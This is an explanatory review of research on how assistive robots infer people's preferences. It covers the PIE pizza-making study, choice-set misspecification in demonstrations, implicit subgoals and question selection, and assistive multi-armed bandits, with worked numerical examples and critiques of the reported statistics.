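Facial expressions are implicit feedback too, but they are hard to interpret. One Space Invaders player looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time, not because of anything the robot did. Reactions may also fade over time. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) analysed recordings of 72 players and found that their faces moved more when the robot came over to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot's timing also changed between those games, which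 may explain part of the difference. But the faces of 40 people posing for a robot photographer also became slightly less expressive over a session.

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a signal that is easier to interpret, the person's own actions during the task. They tested their method, PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback), on people making pizza.

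### One set of weights for two jobs

In the pizza task, only the robot arm fetches ingredients and only the person puts them on the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, so the robot knows the task reward, which Candon and colleagues call the goal reward. It doesn't know how the person likes to work. They may want the cheese on before the sauce, for example, or only one ingredient at a time on the shared workspace. The robot has eight features for such preferences, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many are on the workspace.

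The reward at each step combines the two parts:

$$R(s, a_R, a_H) = R_{\text{task}}(s, a_R, a_H) + \gamma\, R_{\text{pref}}(s, a_R, a_H)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_R$ is the robot's action, $a_H$ is the person's, and $\gamma$ sets how much preferences matter compared with getting the pizza made. Because the roles are fixed, each part splits into a term for the robot and a term for the person. For the preferences, this gives

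$$R_{\text{pref}}(s, a_R, a_H) = w \cdot \phi_R(s, a_R) + w \cdot \phi_H(s, a_H)$$

The features $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ describe different actions, such as the robot fetching cheese and the person spreading it, but the same $w$ appears in both terms. This reflects the *shared-weights assumption* that the weights guiding the person's own actions are also the ones they want the robot to follow. If it holds, every topping the person adds is evidence about what the robot should fetch.

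### From actions and button presses to weights

At each step, the robot sorts the available actions into an accepted set and a rejected set:

| What the person does | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an action in the task | That action | Everything else the person could have done |
| Presses "good job" | The robot's action | Everything else the robot could have done |
| Presses "bad job" | Everything else the robot could have done | The robot's action |

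The first row applies at every step, while the other two apply only when the person presses a button. The robot then looks for the weights that make all the accepted sets so far most probable:

$$L(w) = \prod_{\text{feedback}} \frac{\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{accepted}} B(s,a)}{\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{accepted or rejected}} B(s,a)}, \qquad B(s,a) = \exp\Big(\hat\beta\,\big(R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

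The robot again uses the Boltzmann-rational model, and it can calculate the normaliser exactly because it sums over only a few actions. The model uses the person's $R_{\text{task}}$ and $\phi$ for the person's own actions, and the robot's for button presses. The estimated rationality parameter $\hat\beta$ can also differ between the person's own actions and button presses.

PIE starts with a set of random guesses at $w$. After each step, it adjusts each guess from its current value to raise $L(w)$. Its estimate is the average of the guesses. Candon and colleagues call the set a belief, but its spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. Every guess moves towards weights that fit the data well, so the guesses can end up close together even when quite different weights would fit almost as well.

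Two simplifications in the model affect what the robot learns. First, the model assumes that people consider only the immediate reward of each action. Candon and colleagues find this reasonable for large steps such as adding an ingredient, but the robot would misread someone who clears the workspace to make room for something later. Second, the model treats "good job" as meaning that the robot's action was better than the alternatives, but a person may press the button for any acceptable action.

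### One step with numbers

Suppose there is only one weight, positive if the person wants vegetables on the pizza before meat and negative if they want meat first. An action's feature is 1 if it involves a vegetable and 0 if it involves meat. The two rationality parameters and $\gamma$ all equal 1. All the actions advance the task equally, so the task reward cancels out.

Mushrooms and pepperoni are on the workspace, and the person adds the mushrooms. Meanwhile, the robot chooses between olives, peppers and ham, and fetches the ham. The person presses "bad job".

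| Probability of | Vegetables first, $w = 1$ | Meat first, $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mushrooms, not pepperoni | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Preferring olives or peppers to ham | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The person's own action favours "vegetables first" by 2.7 to 1 and the button press favours it by 2 to 1, so together they favour it by about 5.4 to 1. If PIE had one guess at −1 and another at 1, an adjustment with a step size of 0.1 would move them to −0.87 and 1.04. The guess that fits worse increases more. On this evidence alone, both would increase forever, because a larger weight always fits better. The published formula doesn't limit the weights, so the software presumably does.

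The task reward keeps the robot from inferring too much from actions that the task requires. Suppose the pepperoni had not arrived yet, so the person could only add the mushrooms or wait, and adding them earned 1 for the task while waiting earned 0. Someone who wants vegetables first would then add them with probability 0.88, and someone who wants meat first would do so with probability 0.5. Seeing the person add the mushrooms would therefore favour "vegetables first" by only 1.8 to 1.

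The robot also learns less from a "bad job" press when it has more options. If it had passed over nine vegetables to fetch the ham, the press would favour "vegetables first" by only 1.25 to 1, because something other than ham would be the likely choice under almost any weights.

### Simulated cooks

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of 10 pizzas each, with randomly chosen preferences. They measured the distance between the true preference weights and the robot's estimate of them, and repeated the test with rationality parameters of 0.1, 1 and 10.

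| Evidence used | Average error after 10 pizzas |
|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.15 |
| Actions only | 0.24 |
| Buttons only | 0.25 |

Combining the two gave significantly lower error than using either alone. With a rationality parameter of 1 or 10, combining them gave an error of 0.08 or 0.09.

Some of this advantage comes from having more data, because the simulated people pressed a button at every step, which roughly doubled the number of observations. They also never pressed the wrong button. They pressed "good job" if the robot's action was the best available and "bad job" otherwise. They chose their own actions using the same weights that defined what they wanted from the robot. The simulations therefore show that PIE works when the shared-weights assumption is true, but not whether the assumption is true of real people.

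The error was highest, at 0.44, when the robot learned from button presses alone with a rationality parameter of 0.1. At that setting, the robot treated flawless presses as almost random, so it learned little from them.

A second experiment tested wrong values of $\hat\beta$ more directly. Misjudging how rationally the person acted increased the error significantly. The increase was clearest when the true value was 1 and the robot assumed 10, and so mistook slips for preferences. Misjudging how rationally the person pressed the buttons mattered less. The simulated person's feedback was perfect, and the error was 0.10 when the robot assumed a value of 10 for the presses, which was closer to perfect, and 0.12 when it assumed 1.

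### Twenty-one people and three pizzas each

Twenty-one people, 16 of them students, then made pizzas with a real robot arm. A small tabletop robot talked to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback with two lit buttons on the table. After a practice pizza, each participant chose a preference from a set that the experimenter explained, talked through some hypothetical situations to check that they understood it, and made three pizzas.

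Candon and colleagues inferred each person's preference afterwards from the recordings, once using the actions, once using the button presses and once using both. Nobody worked with a robot that had learned their preference, so the study cannot show whether people would have liked the result or spent less time teaching.

They also fitted both values of $\hat\beta$ to each person's practice pizza, for which everyone had been given a basic preference. A robot in someone's kitchen would need a similar task with a known preference before it could do this.

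| Evidence used | Error in the weights (standard error) | Robot actions that would differ from the best (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.849 (0.055) | 36.4% (5.8) |
| Actions only | 0.911 (0.062) | 33.3% (6.7) |
| Buttons only | 1.005 (0.070) | 46.6% (6.7) |

The second measure, conflict percentage, is how often a simulated robot acting on the learned weights chose an action other than the best one for the person's stated preference.

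The overall test for a difference in weight error among the three conditions gave F(2, 40) = 2.77 and p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Candon and colleagues call this a trend and advise caution. They also found that the error with buttons alone was 0.083 above the average of all three (p = 0.037, 95 percent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.161). But that average includes the buttons-only condition, and they did not compare the conditions in pairs, so the result doesn't show that combining the evidence works better than buttons alone.

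The published figures are enough to estimate those comparisons. Combined evidence differs from actions alone by 0.062, with a standard error of about 0.067, so the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.36). Combined evidence differs from buttons alone by 0.156, which would be significant as a single comparison (p ≈ 0.02) but not after a standard correction for three comparisons (p ≈ 0.06).

The study offers some evidence that buttons alone are the weakest source, but almost no evidence that adding buttons to actions helps. On the second measure, the robot that learned from actions alone did slightly better than the one that used both, but the gap is well within the margin of error, and Candon and colleagues report no significance test for that measure.

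The errors are also large. If the true weights have a length of 1, as is conventional, a robot that set every weight to zero would have an error of 1. The error with the combined evidence was only 15 percent lower. The comparison with the simulations isn't entirely fair, because the real participants made three pizzas instead of 10 and didn't press a button at every step. Even so, a third or more of the robot's actions would have gone against what the person had asked for.

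Candon notes in her dissertation that PIE also treats every piece of feedback the same, even when the two sources disagree, and that how a robot should handle such conflicts is still an open question. If someone adds the cheese first but presses "bad job" when the robot fetches cheese first, PIE's estimate is a compromise between the two, although the person may want the robot to do something different from what they do themselves.

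### When your own actions show what you want from a helper

The shared-weights assumption is most plausible for preferences about the result or the shared space. A person who always puts the sauce on before the cheese probably wants the sauce to arrive first. If they keep putting ingredients back to clear the workspace, they probably don't want the robot to fill it. In both cases, it makes little difference whether the person or the robot acts, because both affect the same pizza or workspace. The study used preferences of this kind, and the participants chose them knowing they would apply to the whole collaboration, so it didn't really test the assumption.

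The assumption is much weaker for preferences about who does the work. In the interview with AIhub, Candon says that she loves to cook and would want a robot to do little more than the dishes, whereas someone who hates cooking might want it to cook the whole meal. Suppose a robot has a feature for chopping vegetables, which is 1 for whoever does the chopping. After watching Candon chop happily for an hour, the robot infers a high weight on chopping and takes over the job. Stronger evidence that she enjoys chopping would make it more likely to do so.

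A designer could fix this and keep the shared weights by setting the feature to 1 when the person chops and −1 when the robot does. The same positive weight would then lead the robot to avoid chopping. But the designer has to know in advance which features need the opposite sign, and the right sign may differ between people. Someone who loves chopping looks much like someone who hates it but does it because nobody else will. To tell them apart, the robot would have to offer to take over and see how the person responds, which the fixed roles in PIE don't allow.

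In Zhao, Simmons and Admoni's *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, each team member, including the robot, may have preferences about how to contribute. Candon and colleagues gave the robot no preferences of its own, which suits an assistant. They could still have given the person one set of weights for their own actions and another for the robot's. The robot would then learn less about its job from the person's actions and have to rely more on the buttons, which people often forget to use.

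A person's actions also depend on what they are able to do. Someone with a weak grip may use the lightest pan because it is the only one they can lift, and may be glad for the robot to fetch the heavy one. PIE could allow for this by leaving the heavy pan out of the person's choice set, but only if the robot knows what the person can lift. Even able people may want a machine to behave differently from how they do, as the driving study showed.

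Researchers could test the assumption by fitting one set of weights to each person's actions and another to their button presses, then checking whether the two agree. The test would be fair only if participants could want different things from themselves and from the robot.

### Joysticks, glances and dishes

In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, Newman (2024) also argues for learning from what people do during a task. The concern is that people find it tiresome to choose between hypothetical options in advance, and their choices may not match what they want once the task is under way.

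Newman also assumes that the person and the robot share a single reward, but relies on this assumption less than PIE does. In the thesis's first task, 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of three marshmallows on a plate. The robot treated each joystick movement as evidence about which marshmallow the person wanted, and in some conditions it helped to steer. Because the person was steering the arm directly, the robot didn't have to infer what they wanted it to do from their actions in a different job, as the robot in PIE does when it works out from a layer of sauce what to fetch next.

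The recordings also included eye movements, which might show where a person wants to go before the joystick does. Newman trained models to sort short stretches of behaviour into five types, such as looking around before moving, following the arm with the eyes, and tapping the joystick in short bursts. Adding gaze to the joystick data helped very little. The best model using gaze and joystick was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the joystick alone and 56 percent for gaze alone.

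The models also worked better for some new people than for others. When Newman trained the combined model on seven people and tested it on an eighth, accuracy ranged from 46 to 70 percent, depending on who was left out. Newman concludes that robots need to personalise how they interpret behaviour. This is different from learning what a person prefers, because two people who want the same marshmallow may look and steer differently on the way to it. A robot that assumes everyone glances for the same reasons could infer the wrong goal before it considers preferences.

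Later in the thesis, Newman turns to tasks with many more possible preferences. In a table-setting study, people were very sensitive to random changes in the objects' positions but much less sensitive to structured changes. A layout's average distance from the one a person preferred was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would accept it.

In another task, a simulated robot loads dishes and a simulated user moves any that it puts in the wrong place. The robot starts with a model trained on many users and updates the model's final linear layer after each correction. When the user's preference suddenly changed, this method did better at first than either a large neural network or a linear model alone, although the large neural network recovered faster in the largest version of the task. Correcting the robot is a natural part of the work, but the user must be physically able to move the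 dishes.

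## People who cannot show the robot what they want

Someone who cannot lift a plate will leave it wherever the robot put it, and a robot that learns from corrections may take that as approval. A robot that learns from demonstrations can make a similar mistake. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. Keeping the cup level requires coordinating many joints, and the person's best attempt still spills 75 percent of the coffee. Most of the movements the arm could make would spill less. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any of those movements will conclude that the person prefers to spill coffee.

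An action is evidence about what someone wants only relative to their choice set, the options they could actually have chosen from.

### One choice, two choice sets

Suppose there are three ways to deliver a bite, each scored on (gentleness, speed). Delivery A is quick but rough (0, 1), B is gentle but slow (1, 0), and C is neither gentle nor quick (0, 0). The person steers the arm, but B takes finer control than they have. They pick A. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the person caring only about gentleness and only about speed, and it uses a rationality parameter of 1.

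| | Robot assumes A, B and C were possible | Robot knows only A and C were possible |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A if they want gentleness | 1/(1 + e + 1) = 0.21 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| Probability of A if they want speed | e/(e + 1 + 1) = 0.58 | e/(e + 1) = 0.73 |
| Belief that they want gentleness | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The first robot treats the choice of A as a rejection of B. The second robot also takes that choice as evidence that the person wants speed, since speed is a reason to prefer A to C, but it treats the evidence as much weaker.

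The gap grows with more data. If this person cares only about gentleness, A and C are equally good to them, so they will pick each about half the time. After five choices of each, the robot with the right choice set favours gentleness by 3.3 to 1, while the other robot favours speed by 148 to 1. The second robot learns nothing from the choices of C, which it considers equally likely whether the person cares about speed or gentleness, and it counts every choice of A as another rejection of B.

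### Why fewer options can be safer

Robots will always get the choice set somewhat wrong, because people's abilities differ so much. Jonnavittula and Losey ask which kind of mistake is safer. Their proofs assume that a person always demonstrates the best trajectory they are able to, and that no two trajectories are equally good. Each demonstration then either rules out a candidate reward function or leaves it possible.

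If the robot's assumed set contains only trajectories the person could have shown, but not all of them, the robot never rules out the true reward function. The demonstration was the best of everything the person could do, so it is also the best in this smaller set. In the worst case, the set contains only the demonstration. Every reward function then explains it equally well, so the robot learns nothing.

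If the robot assumes too large a set of trajectories that the person can produce, the set may include one the person would have preferred but could not produce. The robot then rules out the true reward function and may become certain of a wrong one. When the robot is holding a fork near someone's face, this error seems much worse than remaining unsure.

This guarantee does not fully hold for people who make mistakes. Suppose someone who cares only about gentleness can choose between three deliveries, whose gentleness and speed are (1, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 0), and picks the first. With a rationality parameter of 1, a robot that considers all three options assigns a 69 percent probability to the person wanting gentleness. A robot that leaves out (0, 3) assigns a 55 percent probability to the person wanting speed, because it does not account for the faster delivery they passed up. A short list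 of options can therefore also lead the robot to the wrong preference if it leaves out the option that would have revealed the right one.

The robot can't wait for people to demonstrate everything they can do, because people try to show it good examples. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who can either tilt a mug or turn it over. With a rationality parameter of 5, the person has at most a 29 percent chance of turning it over at least once in 50 demonstrations.

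### Building the smaller set

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot starts with the person's own demonstrations and adds alternatives that should have been at least as easy to produce. It generates them in three ways:

- It bends the demonstrated path slightly at random, as if the person had nudged the joystick the wrong way.
- It looks for a similar path that needs fewer joystick commands.
- It looks for a similar path on which the commands change less from moment to moment.

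For the second of these, the robot searches for the sequence of commands $U$ that minimises

$$\lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration, $g(U)$ is the path that the commands produce, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the robot favours fewer commands over a close match. For the third, it replaces the last term with a penalty on changes between successive commands.

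The robot then applies the usual Bayesian update, with this set of alternatives in the normaliser. In the coffee example, someone who had put in less effort would have spilled even more, so the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. A short list of alternatives also makes the normaliser easy to calculate.

The method assumes that people wanted whatever they did better than a lazier or clumsier version of themselves would have. That assumption will sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who drinks through a straw may tilt the cup towards themselves on purpose. If the lazier and clumsier versions all tilt it further, the robot will infer that the person wanted it upright.

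### Simulations and a joystick study

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated people with different limitations. One steered a point past lava but could see only a short distance. Two others had slow reactions, one while balancing a pole and the other while landing a spacecraft. A fourth guided three race cars but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed people could do anything were overconfident compared with a robot given the true choice set. Robots with the smaller choice sets were more cautious, and the full method was good at finding what the simulated people wanted.

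Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint Franka arm. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker, and carry coffee upright. The experimenters made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In the bin task, the students could not rotate the gripper. In the marker task, the software added random movements, and in the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup.

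Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. The full method estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than both a robot that assumed any demonstration was possible and one that considered only random variations. Participants also rated it higher (p < 0.01), and one called it "the only one I would trust".

The result is encouraging, but the experimenters designed the limitation, and it was the same for everyone in a given task. Outside an experiment, a person with a tremor or a weak grip has limits that may change during the day. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that settings such as $\lambda$ need tuning and may depend on the environment.

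Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, apply a similar idea to robots that copy a policy without estimating a reward function. The robot treats every action within a certain distance of the demonstrated one as something the person might have meant, and looks for a simple policy that fits. With actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, they recommend a distance from 0.2 for skilled teachers to 0.5 for beginners. They found that this helped in tests that included data from 20 people, but it could also remove a small habit that someone cares about.

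### Which mistakes about the choice set do harm

A person can also overlook an option that they are physically able to take. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper peanuts next to them on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

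Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the robot's assumed choice set leaves out real options, adds impossible ones, or does both, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across the real and assumed sets. They tested each combination 24 times in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrated a route past lava. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

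| Robot's assumed set | Person could choose the best option? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Adds impossible options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Adds impossible options | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | Mixed | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows show opposite kinds of error, and swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret over such pairs is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set, although any single error can still do harm.

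The results in the last row are by far the worst. When the robot both adds impossible options and leaves out real ones, the person's choice can be the worst option on its list. In one case, both routes available to the simulated person were poor, and they took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the one they had rejected. The robot inferred that they wanted a long route with a lot of lava, the opposite of the truth. A few extreme cases like this dominate the average, and the highest regret was 24.7.

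Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, because that makes the worst combination less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey advise the opposite. For someone who cannot make the movement they prefer, Freedman and colleagues' own figures give some support to a small set. If the robot assumes every movement was possible, it makes the error in the fourth row, where mean regret is 0.23. If it considers only movements the person can make, it leaves out the unreachable one and makes the error in the first row, where mean regret is 0.04. With 24 tests per row and results this variable, the difference could easily be due to chance.

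A small set is also safe only if the person could have done everything in it. If one of the generated alternatives is better than the demonstration but beyond the person's ability, the last row applies again. This is a good reason to generate alternatives simpler or clumsier than the demonstration, since these will usually be worse.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that adding impossible options makes a robot overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' tests it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person. Once the robot allows for mistakes, adding impossible options can make it either overconfident or underconfident. In the three-delivery example, adding B raised the robot's confidence in speed from 0.59 to 0.73. If the added delivery had instead been as quick as A, confidence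 would have fallen to 0.56.

### Unable, distracted or indifferent

Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about features that varied a lot between demonstrations, represent a similar problem without changing the choice set. They give each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

If someone cannot control the cup's tilt at all, $\beta_i$ for tilt is zero. The weight $w_i$ then has no effect on what they demonstrate, so their demonstrations are consistent with any value of $w_i$. Someone who can control the tilt but doesn't care about it has a weight of zero, and their demonstrations look the same as those of someone who cannot control it.

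In a study of 12 people by Merker and colleagues, the robot's reward estimate improved when it named the feature it was unsure of before asking for more demonstrations. The estimate got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Much of the benefit came from the robot having information about which feature people were now attending to. When the researchers gave all three versions that information, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not reduce participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

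This kind of question helps someone who was concentrating on something else, but someone who can't hold the cup level can't do it on request either. They may still be able to answer a question about it. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method for people with paralysis that learns from what they say.

### Giving people more options

Another approach helps people give better demonstrations. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) noticed that skilled operators could say exactly what was going wrong in tasks they kept failing, such as carrying a plate of small tomatoes. In their system, a coding agent writes software that filters the operator's commands, for instance by limiting how far the plate can tilt. On three tasks, the success rate of demonstrations rose from 0–10 percent to 70–90 percent.

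A filter like this also changes the options the operator can choose from. If the software keeps the plate level, a level plate is no longer evidence that the operator wanted it level. A robot that infers preferences from filtered demonstrations would have to account for the filter.

People can also improve with practice. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a study of 20 novices in which robots that learned a block-handling task from trained participants succeeded 63 percentage points more often than those that learned from untrained ones. Some of the advantage remained two months later. However, the aim was for the robot to complete the task. In simulation, variation in path and timing made learning harder. Training people to be more consistent might also remove differences that reflect what each of them likes.

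In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) let a robot improve on what a person could show it. A joystick that controls one direction at a time forces people to move an arm slowly and in segments. The robot learns how close each state is to the goal, ignores the person's route and looks for a faster one. A real arm trained this way picked up an object in 12 seconds, while one that copied the person took 100. This approach is based on the assumption that people are slow only because of the joystick, but someone teaching a robot to feed them may move it slowly because they want to eat slowly.

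### Requirements that seem too obvious to mention

In all these cases, the robot may be wrong about what the person can do, and the person may also be wrong about the robot's abilities. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone asks a robot for coffee and expects dark roast, because they believe the robot can reach only the shelf where it is kept. They see no need to specify the roast. But the robot can also reach the light roast, and it may take their silence to mean that either will do.

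Tulli and colleagues describe this with two Markov decision processes, one for the robot's view of the task and one for the person's. Both have the same states, actions, starting point and goal, but they differ in what each action leads to. A *bottleneck state* is one that every route to the goal passes through. The person's *implicit subgoals* are bottleneck states in their own model that they also want the robot to visit. The person doesn't mention these subgoals because, as far as they know, the robot can't avoid them.

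The robot doesn't know the person's model, so it considers a set of possible ones. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, it finds the best plan given a small reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for passing through that state. If that plan has a positive value, some route to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. There may be infinitely many possible models, because actions can have random outcomes with any probabilities. But bottlenecks depend only on which outcomes are possible, so the robot can treat each outcome as a separate action that always produces it. That leaves a finite number of models to check.

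Every bottleneck the robot finds becomes a candidate for a hidden subgoal. If the robot can visit all the candidates on its way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it has to ask the person which ones matter. Tulli and colleagues expect people to recognise an implicit subgoal when the robot asks about it, but not to list their implicit subgoals in advance.

### Choosing the questions

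The robot chooses the question with the lowest expected total cost:

$$Q(s) = C(s) + P(s \in I)\,V_{\text{yes}} + P(s \notin I)\,V_{\text{no}}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the cost of asking about state $s$, $I$ is the set of implicit subgoals, and the two $V$ terms are the expected costs of any further questions after each answer. The robot stops asking when it can satisfy every subgoal that might remain, or when it has established that it can't satisfy them all.

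Suppose a robot is guiding a tourist who might want to pass a port, a market and an old bridge, with an even chance for each. The bridge is closed, and no available route passes both the port and the market. If the robot asks about the bridge first, a "yes" ends the questions, because no route can meet all the tourist's wishes. After a "no", it asks about the port. If the tourist doesn't care about the port, the robot can go past the market without asking. Otherwise, it also needs to ask about the market. This takes 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 if the robot starts with the port and three if it asks about every place.

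Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the robot to ask first about the candidates it can't reach at all, in any order.

The rule penalizes questions very heavily and unwanted visits hardly at all. If the port and the market were both easy to pass, the robot would take the tourist past both, even if the tourist had no interest in either. The rule also cannot represent something that the person expected and hoped to avoid.

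### Fewer questions, but the right ones?

In simulated grid worlds with 16 squares, the robot asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, while a robot that asked about every candidate needed 3.7 to 4.8. With 64 squares, it asked 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments. It asked no fewer questions in the fourth, Four Rooms, which had few bottlenecks. (Tulli and colleagues report a reduction of 0 percent for the 16-square version of Four Rooms, but their counts, 2.0 and 3.7, give 46 percent.) Working out which candidates the robot could satisfy took more than five minutes with 64 squares, and a real kitchen would have far more states.

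Tulli and colleagues then asked 54 people online which of two robots they would buy. Participants saw each robot ask its questions and watched a video of it doing the task. One robot asked about every possible location or action, and the other asked a single question about a bottleneck. The second robot was chosen by 68.5 percent of participants (p = 0.009). The preference was significant when the robots acted as tour guides (20 of 28 people, p = 0.03) but not when they made coffee (17 of 26, p = 0.16). The first robot asked 22 questions as a tour guide and five when making coffee.

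People may simply have preferred the robot that asked fewer questions. To show that the choice of question mattered, the study would have needed to compare that robot with one that asked a single question about something else.

The study also raises doubts about the assumption that people answer correctly. Only 68 percent of participants' answers matched the best way to carry out the task. Tulli and colleagues take the mismatches to confirm that people's expectations differ from what is best for the robot to do. But some participants may have misunderstood the questions, and the method cannot recover from a wrong answer.

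## Helping someone who is still learning what they like

A person may also answer a question about their preferences wrongly because they don't know them yet. Someone who has never been fed by a robot can't tell whether they prefer gentle or quick deliveries until they have tried both, and one bad bite may put them off the kind that suits them better. Most of the methods so far assume that people know their own preferences, even if they act on them imperfectly.

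Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop that assumption. They start from the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of $N$ options. Each option gives a random reward around its own average, and the player doesn't know the averages. Trying unfamiliar options costs reward now but may reveal something better. Regret after $T$ rounds is

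$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\big)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$.

In the assistive version, the person requests an option based on how much they liked the options they have tried. The robot then decides which option to deliver, and it can ignore the request. The person experiences the result, but the robot observes only what they requested and what it delivered, never how much they liked it. Over time, the person learns more about their true preferences, which do not change.

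### Following someone who already knows

If the person already knows what they like and only slips occasionally, the robot can simply deliver whatever they have requested most often. The chance that a worse option leads the count falls exponentially with the number of requests, so the robot makes only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long it works. Chan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}] \le \sum_{i \ne *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\big)^2}$$

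where $f_i$ is how often the person requests option $i$, and the star marks the best option. Suppose someone likes 80 percent of gentle bites and 40 percent of quick ones, with a liked bite worth 1. If they ask for gentle 90 percent of the time, the expected regret is at most $0.4/0.4 = 1$, or one liked bite over the robot's whole working life. If they ask for it only 55 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 80, but it is still finite.

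A player who has to learn the averages can't do as well. In an ordinary bandit problem, every strategy has some sets of options for which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The assistive version is at least as hard, because the robot gets its information second-hand.

### One bad bite

Delivering the most frequent request can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose they know they like a familiar delivery half the time, and they would like a new one 80 percent of the time but have never tried it. They request the new one first, and there is a 20 percent chance that they dislike the bite. If they do, and they always request whatever has been best so far, they go back to the familiar delivery. The robot does too, if it breaks ties by choosing the latest request. Neither tries the new delivery again, so from then on the person likes 50 percent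 of bites on average instead of 80 percent.

Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing has a nonzero probability of getting stuck in this way. The robot wrongly treats each request as fresh evidence. After 500 bites, it has counted 499 requests for the familiar delivery, but they all result from one bad bite.

The robot can solve this problem by exploring on the person's behalf. It occasionally delivers each option regardless of what the person requests, doing so less and less often but never stopping. The rest of the time, it delivers the option the person has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then shrinks to zero, provided that the person most often requests the option that has given the best results so far. The person can make many mistakes and doesn't need to explore.

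Suppose the robot in the example delivers the new option at bites 10 and 20, and the person likes it both times. They have now liked it two times out of three, so they start asking for it. But the robot has already counted 19 requests for the familiar delivery, so it doesn't switch until around bite 40. The proof guarantees that the pair will eventually find the best option, but not how soon.

The model also understates the drawbacks of exploration at a meal. The reward depends only on which option the person gets, so there is no separate penalty for overruling them. And the robot has to keep trying every option, including ones the person has disliked many times. A real feeding robot would need to exclude unsafe options, and it should probably ask before serving a bite that nobody requested.

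### A poor learner who is easy to help

Someone using *win-stay-lose-shift*, a very simple learning strategy, asks for the same kind of bite again if they liked the last one and a different kind if they didn't. Suppose they like gentle bites 80 percent of the time and quick bites 40 percent of the time. Choosing alone, they would end up with quick bites a quarter of the time and enjoy, on average, one fewer bite in ten than if they always chose gentle ones. They would never improve, because they forget everything before the last bite.

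A robot that knows the person's strategy can remember for them:

| Bite | Person asks for | So the last bite was | Robot delivers | Does the person like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gentle | – | Gentle | Yes |
| 2 | Gentle | Liked | Quick, to test it | No |
| 3 | Gentle | Disliked | Gentle | Yes |
| 4 | Gentle | Liked | Gentle | No |
| 5 | Quick | Disliked | Gentle, despite the request | Yes |
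| 6 | Gentle | Liked | Gentle | |

The requests at bites 2 and 3 are the same, but the first shows that the person liked a gentle bite and the second that they disliked a quick one. At bite 5, the robot has worked out that they liked two of three gentle bites and disliked the only quick one, so it has reason to ignore the request.

Because every request reveals the last reward, the robot has the same information as a player who sees the rewards directly. It can therefore use the best known bandit strategy, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit problem. A person who learns better alone may be harder to help if their requests reveal less about their last reward.

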